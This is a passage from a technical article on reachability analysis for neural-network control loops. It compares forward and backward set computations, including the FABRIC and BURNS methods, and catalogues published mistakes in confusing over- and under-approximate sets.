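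For comparison, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 near-collisions, or about one in 88,000 runs. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, a batch averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million runs. The random failures at equal altitude all involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. The fastest of these slow aircraft flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882.

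The search also produced a proof for a narrower range of conditions, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It finished in about 32 minutes and found no path to a near-collision, so the rounded system is safe at the one-second time steps at these speeds. The original system could still be unsafe, but an operator could make the proof apply by deploying the system with the rounding included.

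Both results assume perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions limit the safety proof much more than the disproofs, because a system that fails under ideal conditions is already unsafe.

### The undecided band

According to the survey *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a reachability analyser returns either a proof that the unsafe set is unreachable or an execution that reaches it. With approximate sets, the result can also be inconclusive, because some states lie in the superset but not in the subset.

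In the undisturbed running example, the bounds on the cell [−0.25, 1] leave the states from 1/6 to 5/6 undecided. Of these, the states from 1/2 upward reach [0, 0.5] and the rest miss it. Simulation can show whether any one of these states reaches [0, 0.5], but it cannot do so for the whole interval.

Splitting the cell narrows the band. After a cut at 5/8, the neuron is active throughout the right piece, where the bounds are exact and certify every state. On the left piece, the bounds become

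9/14 − 3x/7 ≤ x' ≤ 1 − 3x/7.

They exclude every state below 1/3, so the undecided band shrinks from [1/6, 5/6] to [1/3, 5/8], less than half its former length. A second cut at 3/8 removes the band. The bounds then prove that all states up to 3/8 miss the target. Between 3/8 and 5/8, the bounds are exact and place the boundary at 1/2.

Only cells with undecided states need further splitting. As the bounds tighten, these cells gather along the boundary of the preimage, but there can still be many. Halving the cell width multiplies the number along the boundary by roughly 2 in two dimensions and 32 in six.

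Splitting cannot settle states whose outcome depends on the disturbance, such as 0.5 when |w| ≤ 0.1. Tighter bounds can show that both outcomes are possible, but they cannot make either one certain.

### Why forward analysis needs only supersets

Forward analysis can prove both avoidance and arrival with the same over-approximation. Let Rₜ be a superset of the states that the loop can occupy t steps after starting in S. If Rₜ does not overlap A, the loop is not in A at step t. If Rₜ lies inside G, the loop is in G at step t. Neither test can pass wrongly, though extra states in Rₜ can make one fail even when its conclusion is true.

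For example, the undisturbed loop goes from [0.6, 0.9] to [0.1, 0.4] in one step. The set [0.1, 0.4] proves that the loop is then inside [0, 0.5] and outside [0.6, 0.7].

A backward test compares the computed set with S instead of with the target. Extra states make the set less likely to be disjoint from S but more likely to contain it, so proving avoidance requires a superset of the true backward reachable set, while proving arrival requires a subset. Akinwande and colleagues therefore needed two backward runs to check both properties in their experiments, but only one forward run.

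If the sets are exact, it makes no difference whether an avoidance proof uses forward or backward sets. Mitchell proves that the two tests are equivalent when the system must be safe for every input. Ascari and colleagues find a similar equivalence in program logic between forward and backward over-approximation, but not between forward and backward under-approximation.

The direction of computation also affects numerical accuracy. Mitchell warns that backward computation is more likely to be unstable in continuous systems with strong contraction, where nearby trajectories converge as time moves forward. The same trajectories spread apart when followed backward, so small errors grow.

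### Proving that a loop reaches its goal safely

A reach-avoid proof shows that every trajectory from S reaches the goal without entering the unsafe set on the way. It is enough to combine the reaching certificate for G with the avoidance certificate for A:

S ⊆ Iₖ,

S ∩ Oₜ = ∅ for t = 0, 1, ..., k.

As before, the trajectories must also stay in D.

The reaching certificate alone does not show that trajectories avoid A, even if A overlaps neither the starting set nor the goal. In the undisturbed running example, let S = [1.6, 1.9] and G = [0, 0.5]. The loop maps S to [−0.9, −0.6] and then to [0.1, 0.4], so every trajectory from S reaches the goal at step 2. If A = [−0.8, −0.7], trajectories that start between 1.7 and 1.8 pass through A at step 1. The avoidance certificate correctly fails for S, because the one-step may-reach set of A includes [1.7, 1.8]. The smaller starting set [1.82, 1.9]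 meets both conditions.

An analyst can also prove both properties with subsets alone by working back one step at a time and removing the unsafe states from the goal and from each subset. Every trajectory then moves from one safe set to the next until it reaches the goal. In the example, removing A from the one-step piece [−1, −0.5] leaves two intervals. Going back another step on the positive side gives all states from 1.5 to 2 except those between 1.7 and 1.8. This method does not work with a joint computation that checks only where trajectories end, because such a computation does not confine the intermediate states to known safe sets.

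### Joining forward and backward sets

FABRIC, the combined strategy that gives Akinwande and colleagues' paper its name, divides a proof over T steps into F forward steps from S and B backward steps from the target, with F + B = T. To prove arrival, it checks that

R_F ⊆ I_B.

Every trajectory is in R_F after F steps, and from any state in I_B the loop is in the goal after B steps. To prove avoidance, FABRIC checks that none of the forward sets R₀ to R_F overlaps A, and that R_F does not overlap any of the supersets O₀ to O_B. The forward sets cover the first F steps of the trajectory, and the backward supersets cover the rest.

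In the example with S = [1.6, 1.9], one forward step gives [−0.9, −0.6]. This interval lies inside [−1, −0.5], which is part of the one-step backward set for the goal, so the two computations together prove arrival at step 2. The backward set only has to contain the forward set at the step where the two computations meet, which can help when the backward subset for the full number of steps is too small to contain S.

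Akinwande and colleagues analysed at least three quarters of the steps forward, because a backward step usually takes more computation. They compared FABRIC with their earlier forward method on the TORA cart, the unicycle and the attitude model. The table gives times in seconds for the medium networks.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
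|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

On TORA, forward analysis takes only a few seconds, so the backward computation adds more time than it saves. With the three network sizes, FABRIC took about eight times as long to check both properties.

On the unicycle, FABRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster for each property separately, and 2.2 to 3.7 times faster when the times for the two properties are added. Replacing only three of the 50 forward steps produced this speedup, perhaps by shortening the last joint forward computation. The published times do not separate the forward and backward phases, so they are not enough to confirm this explanation.

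On the attitude model, FABRIC was about 1.7 times faster for avoidance but 1.2 to 1.5 times slower for arrival. Checking both took roughly twice as long as forward analysis alone. Running the shared forward phase once and reusing its result could reduce this total. The arrival proof for the medium network took about 3,900 seconds longer than the avoidance proof, probably because the search for an inner box needs repeated forward checks.

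## How the two kinds of set get confused

In 2021, Everett and colleagues used P̄ for a subset of the states from which the network leads to the target. In 2022, Rober and colleagues, including two of the same authors, used P̄ for a superset. Both papers' algorithms list their output only as set "approximations". A reader who carries a formula or plot from one paper to the other can easily reverse what it proves.

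The algorithms in the published cases below are sound under their stated assumptions, but there are mistakes in the explanations and, in one case, in a supporting proof. These mistakes matter because an engineer who follows the explanation instead of the algorithm can issue a false certificate.

### Proving avoidance with a subset

Suppose [0, 0.5] is an obstacle and the loop starts in [0.6, 0.8]. The loop goes from [0.6, 0.8] to [0.2, 0.4], so it hits the obstacle from every starting state. The bounds on the cell [−0.25, 1] give the subset [5/6, 1], which leaves out the starting states only because the bounds are too loose to certify them. An analyst who takes the lack of overlap as an avoidance certificate would wrongly conclude that the loop is safe.

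Looser bounds make the problem worse. With bounds taken over all of D, the subset is empty, so every starting set would pass. With the exact bounds over [1/6, 1], the subset grows to [1/2, 1] and the starting set no longer passes. Loosening the bounds can lose certificates but should never add them, so if it lets more starting sets pass, the analyst is using the wrong kind of set.

Everett and colleagues prove that their backward formula returns only subsets of the true backward reachable set. Yet they introduce the method by saying that the target may be a goal or a collision set, and that "either way" the framework can guarantee that the system will reach or avoid it. This wording could lead readers to use an under-approximation to certify safety. Rober and colleagues objected that under-approximations cannot guarantee safety "because they may miss some states that reach the target set".

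The objection is right if the obstacle itself is the target. The formula can still prove avoidance if the analyst makes the region outside the obstacle the target, as the complement identity suggests. On the cell [−0.25, 1], the successors of x are all above 0.5 if 0.6 − 0.6x > 0.5, or x < 1/6. The loop is certain to miss the obstacle from these states, which are exactly the ones outside the superset [1/6, 1]. For a box-shaped obstacle in several dimensions, the same calculation gives one inequality per face, and a state is safe for the next step if it satisfies at least one of them.

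### Reading a superset as certain arrival

Now let [0, 0.5] be a goal. The starting set [0.2, 0.4] lies inside the superset [1/6, 1], but the loop takes it to [0.6, 0.8], so every state in it misses the goal.

In one sentence of their journal paper, Rober and colleagues mistakenly recommend over-approximations for checking whether a set of states is "guaranteed to go to an obstacle/avoid set". Membership in an over-approximation does not guarantee this. The preceding sentence is more accurate because it is about checking whether a state can possibly reach the target. But that check can only rule states out, because a state inside the over-approximation may reach the target only under the relaxed bounds.

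The shorter conference paper has the right wording in the corresponding passage. Rober and colleagues want an under-approximation to contain states that will "certainly" lead to a goal, and an over-approximation to contain all states from which the network "could" drive the system into an obstacle. But in the caption of that paper's first figure, they write that the estimates define the states that "will lead to the obstacle". They correct this in the journal version, writing that the estimates approximate those states.

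The slip doesn't affect any of the results, because both papers call a system safe only if its starting set lies outside all the supersets, which is the correct test.

If engineers mistake an over-approximate backward reachable set for an under-approximate one when the target is an obstacle, they treat a possible false alarm as a proven collision and may retrain a controller that was safe. When the target is a goal, the same mistake can lead them to certify that the system reaches the goal from states where it never does.

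### Treating a hull of successful samples as a subset

Suppose an analyst simulates one step from −1, −0.6, 0.6 and 1. The successors are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so all four samples reach [0, 0.5]. Their convex hull is [−1, 1], which contains 0, but the loop goes from 0 to 1, outside [0, 0.5]. The four samples alone are a valid under-approximation, but the hull adds states that the analyst hasn't checked. A million more successful samples would not help, because the hull would still be [−1, 1].

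A box around the samples can include points outside the true set, even if that set is convex. For example, if the true set is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 and the samples are its four tips, the smallest box around them is a square whose corner (1, 1) lies outside the diamond.

Samples that reach the target do certify their whole convex hull if the plant is affine, the target is convex and all the samples lie in the same piece of the network. The closed-loop map is then affine on the hull, so it takes the hull to the hull of the samples' successors, which lies inside the target. For example, simulations from 0.6 and 1 certify all of [0.6, 1], because the neuron is active throughout that interval. Over several steps, the trajectories must share a piece at every step.

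HyBReach-LP uses a box Q around the successful samples to guide its splitting. Rober and colleagues make this mistake when they call Q an under-approximation of the true set, which the interval [−1, 1] shows is wrong. Q under-approximates the smallest box around the true set. That is enough to justify not splitting inside Q, because the final superset is also a box.

A misleading Q can waste computation but can't produce a false certificate. If the algorithm instead kept its cells as a union, splitting inside Q could remove the gap around 0, so skipping those splits would lose accuracy.

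CRISP also starts from a hull of good points, but Akinwande and colleagues treat the resulting box as a candidate that still has to pass the forward check.

### Treating a failed inclusion test as a failure to arrive

With a seed at 0.7, BURNS finds the ball [0.5, 0.9] for the goal [0, 0.5]. The starting set [0.92, 0.98] lies completely outside this ball, so the inclusion test fails. The loop still reaches the goal from every state in the starting set, landing between 0.02 and 0.08.

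Sidrane and Tumova blur this distinction when they report the results for their two starting sets. They write that the first set "satisfies goal reaching" with 15 and 25 seeds per step, and that the second "does not for any value" of the number of seeds. A figure caption calls one set safe and the other unsafe.

The number of seeds affects the computed subset but not the robot, so the sentence makes sense only as a report on the test. The paper's formal results are stated more carefully than its summary. They show that a pass with under-approximate sets is sound and include no conclusion from a failure.

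"Unsafe" is harder to defend. The experiment has no unsafe set, and a robot that misses its goal is not necessarily in danger.

The second starting set may well fail to reach the goal in time. Its centre is about 6.4 units from the nearest point of the goal, compared with 5.5 for the first set, and the analysis covers only seven steps. But even with 25 seeds, the subsets left out an estimated 6 percent of the true set, and some or all of the second starting set could lie in that part. One simulated trajectory that started in the second set and missed the goal at all seven steps would have justified the words "does not".

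A related mistake is to confuse soundness with usefulness. Akinwande and colleagues write that BURNS could not compute a "valid" inner set on their harder benchmarks. On the unicycle, BURNS returned sets with zero volume. These sets are valid because they contain no state that misses the goal, but they have almost no practical use.

### Assuming that an enclosure always shrinks or enlarges the preimage

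The backward set computed from an enclosure can be larger or smaller than the true one. The enclosure allows more successors than the true loop, so the set can grow if only some successor must reach the target and shrink if every successor must. On the cell [−0.25, 1], "some successor" gave [1/6, 1] and "every successor" gave [5/6, 1], while the true set is [1/2, 1].

The distinction disappears when each state has one successor, so a definition written for an ordinary function can safely omit it. The omission matters only when someone applies the definition to an enclosure, which can give a state several possible successors.

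This happens in the BURNS paper, whose definition of the backward reachable set assumes one successor per state. Lemma IV.6 applies that definition to an enclosure and states that the enclosure's backward set lies inside the true one. The definition is usually read as "there exists a trajectory ending in the target", which means "some successor". Under this reading, the lemma does not extend to an arbitrary goal, because [1/6, 1] is not a subset of [1/2, 1].

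The lemma's proof works only because of the target it considers. Sidrane and Tumova take a domain X and let the target be the set of all true successors of X. The true backward set is then all of X, so any set of states chosen from X is a subset of it, whatever the enclosure. To apply the result to an actual goal, the next lemma sets X equal to the goal's true backward set. In the running example, X would be [1/2, 1], so the comparison would leave out the states from 1/6 to 1/2, which "some successor" wrongly adds.

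With the wording "every successor", the claim is correct for any goal, because the true successor is one of those the enclosure allows.

The algorithm requires every successor to lie in the goal's interior, although its optimization problem contains no explicit "for all". It stops each ball at the nearest state with at least one successor outside that interior. The algorithm is therefore sound if the solver finds the true minimum and the domain is large enough, but Lemma IV.6 does not prove this.

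The sign of the goal constraint matters just as much. The sentence introducing the paper's multi-step lemma places the final state inside the goal, but the actual optimization problem requires it to be outside the goal's interior. A program built from that sentence would return the seed itself, at distance zero, so the resulting ball would be sound but contain only the seed.

### Using the wrong bound from an interrupted solver

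If a solver stops early while minimizing a quantity, the true minimum may lie anywhere between the proven lower bound and the best solution found.

In the BURNS search from a seed at 0.7, the nearest miss is 0.5, at a distance of 0.2. Suppose the time limit expires when the best miss found so far is 0.45, at a distance of 0.25, and the proven lower bound is 0.15. A ball of radius 0.25 is [0.45, 0.95], which contains 0.48, and the loop takes that point to 0.52, outside the goal. If the radius is 0.15 instead, the loop takes the whole ball, [0.55, 0.85], to [0.15, 0.45], inside the goal.

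The same mistake can make a superset too small. On the cell [−0.25, 1], the smallest state that may reach the obstacle [0, 0.5] under the linear bounds is 1/6. If the solver stops after finding only 0.6, and the analyst uses this as the left edge, the box is [0.6, 1]. The starting set [0.52, 0.58] would then seem safe, although the loop hits the obstacle from every state in that set. For the right edge, where the solver maximizes, the analyst needs the proven upper bound.

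In their proof for BURNS, Sidrane and Tumova explicitly assume that the solver finds the true optimum. Anyone who adds a time limit has to replace that assumption. Akinwande and colleagues set a time limit in their comparison, and they say that all reported results use certified bounds on the optimum.

Later in the same paper, they write that the sets from BURNS "are not certified" and are only assumed to be so by construction. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the radius is a proven lower bound, the solver's proof that no miss lies closer to the seed certifies the ball. The ball lacks only the separate forward check that SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN carry out. Running that check on each ball would help catch programming errors, but it could also reject a sound ball if the forward bounds were too loose.

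Solvers also tend to stop once the best solution is close enough to the proven bound. With a relative tolerance of 0.01 percent, a solver could report a minimum of 0.2 as 0.20002. Using the proven bound avoids this error too.

Some tests check only whether a solution exists. Sidrane and Tumova, for example, search for a starting state outside all the boxes. The certificate requires a proof that no such state exists, so a search that stops early without finding one does not show that the boxes cover the starting set. Suppose the only box is [0.5, 0.9] and the starting set is [0.45, 0.9]. The solver could stop before it finds the uncovered state 0.47, from which the loop goes to 0.53, outside the goal.

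### Proving arrival with a subset of the wrong set

A correctly computed subset of a backward reachable set does not show that the network reaches the goal if the full set includes states that reach it only under a different control or a favourable disturbance. For example, the interval [−0.2, 0.2] lies inside the backreachable set [−1, 2], so from each state in that interval some admissible control takes the plant to the goal [0, 0.5], but the network's control takes it to [0.8, 1].

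A subset of the backreachable set may lie inside, outside or partly inside the network's backprojection set. The car that missed its target without the optimizer's corrections had started in a correctly computed subset of the backreachable set.

With a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in magnitude, the interval [0.42, 0.48] lies inside the may-reach set. From 0.45, the loop lands between 0.45 and 0.65, so it reaches the goal only if w is −0.05 or lower. A simulation with such a disturbance would reach the goal and might seem to confirm the false certificate.

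The reverse mistake is to prove avoidance with a superset of the must-reach set. In the disturbed example, the must-reach set of the obstacle [0, 0.5] is 0.6 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9, which does not overlap the starting set [0.95, 1.05]. Yet from x = 1, the loop hits the obstacle whenever w is zero or positive. The January 2026 outline of the FABRIC search rules allowed this mistake because it defined only must-reach sets, even for obstacles.

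The later FABRIC paper by Akinwande and colleagues corrects this, but it says that earlier work defined backward reachable sets as the states that reach a target "under any admissible control", which could mean at least one control or all of them. The formula in Rober and colleagues' work requires at least one. If it required all of them, the set in the running example would be empty instead of [−1, 2].

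Everett and colleagues recommend the backreachable set when the controller is a black box or does not exist yet. The set can be used to rule out states, since no controller within the control limits can reach the target from outside it, but it does not guarantee that the controller engineers eventually build will reach the target from every state inside it.

### Questions to ask of a published set

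1. Is the target an obstacle or a goal?
2. Does the network choose the control, or can an optimizer choose it?
3. If there is a disturbance, does a state belong to the set when one disturbance leads to the target, or only when all of them do?
4. Does the computed set contain the true set or lie inside it, and is there a proof? Successful samples alone are not enough.
5. If the method uses an enclosure, does it require some successor to lie in the target, or every successor?
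6. Did every solver call finish, and if not, did the authors use the proven bound?
7. For which time steps, and over which domain, does the proof hold?
8. What do the authors conclude when the test fails?
9. Would looser bounds let more starting sets pass? If so, the set is of the wrong kind for the claim.
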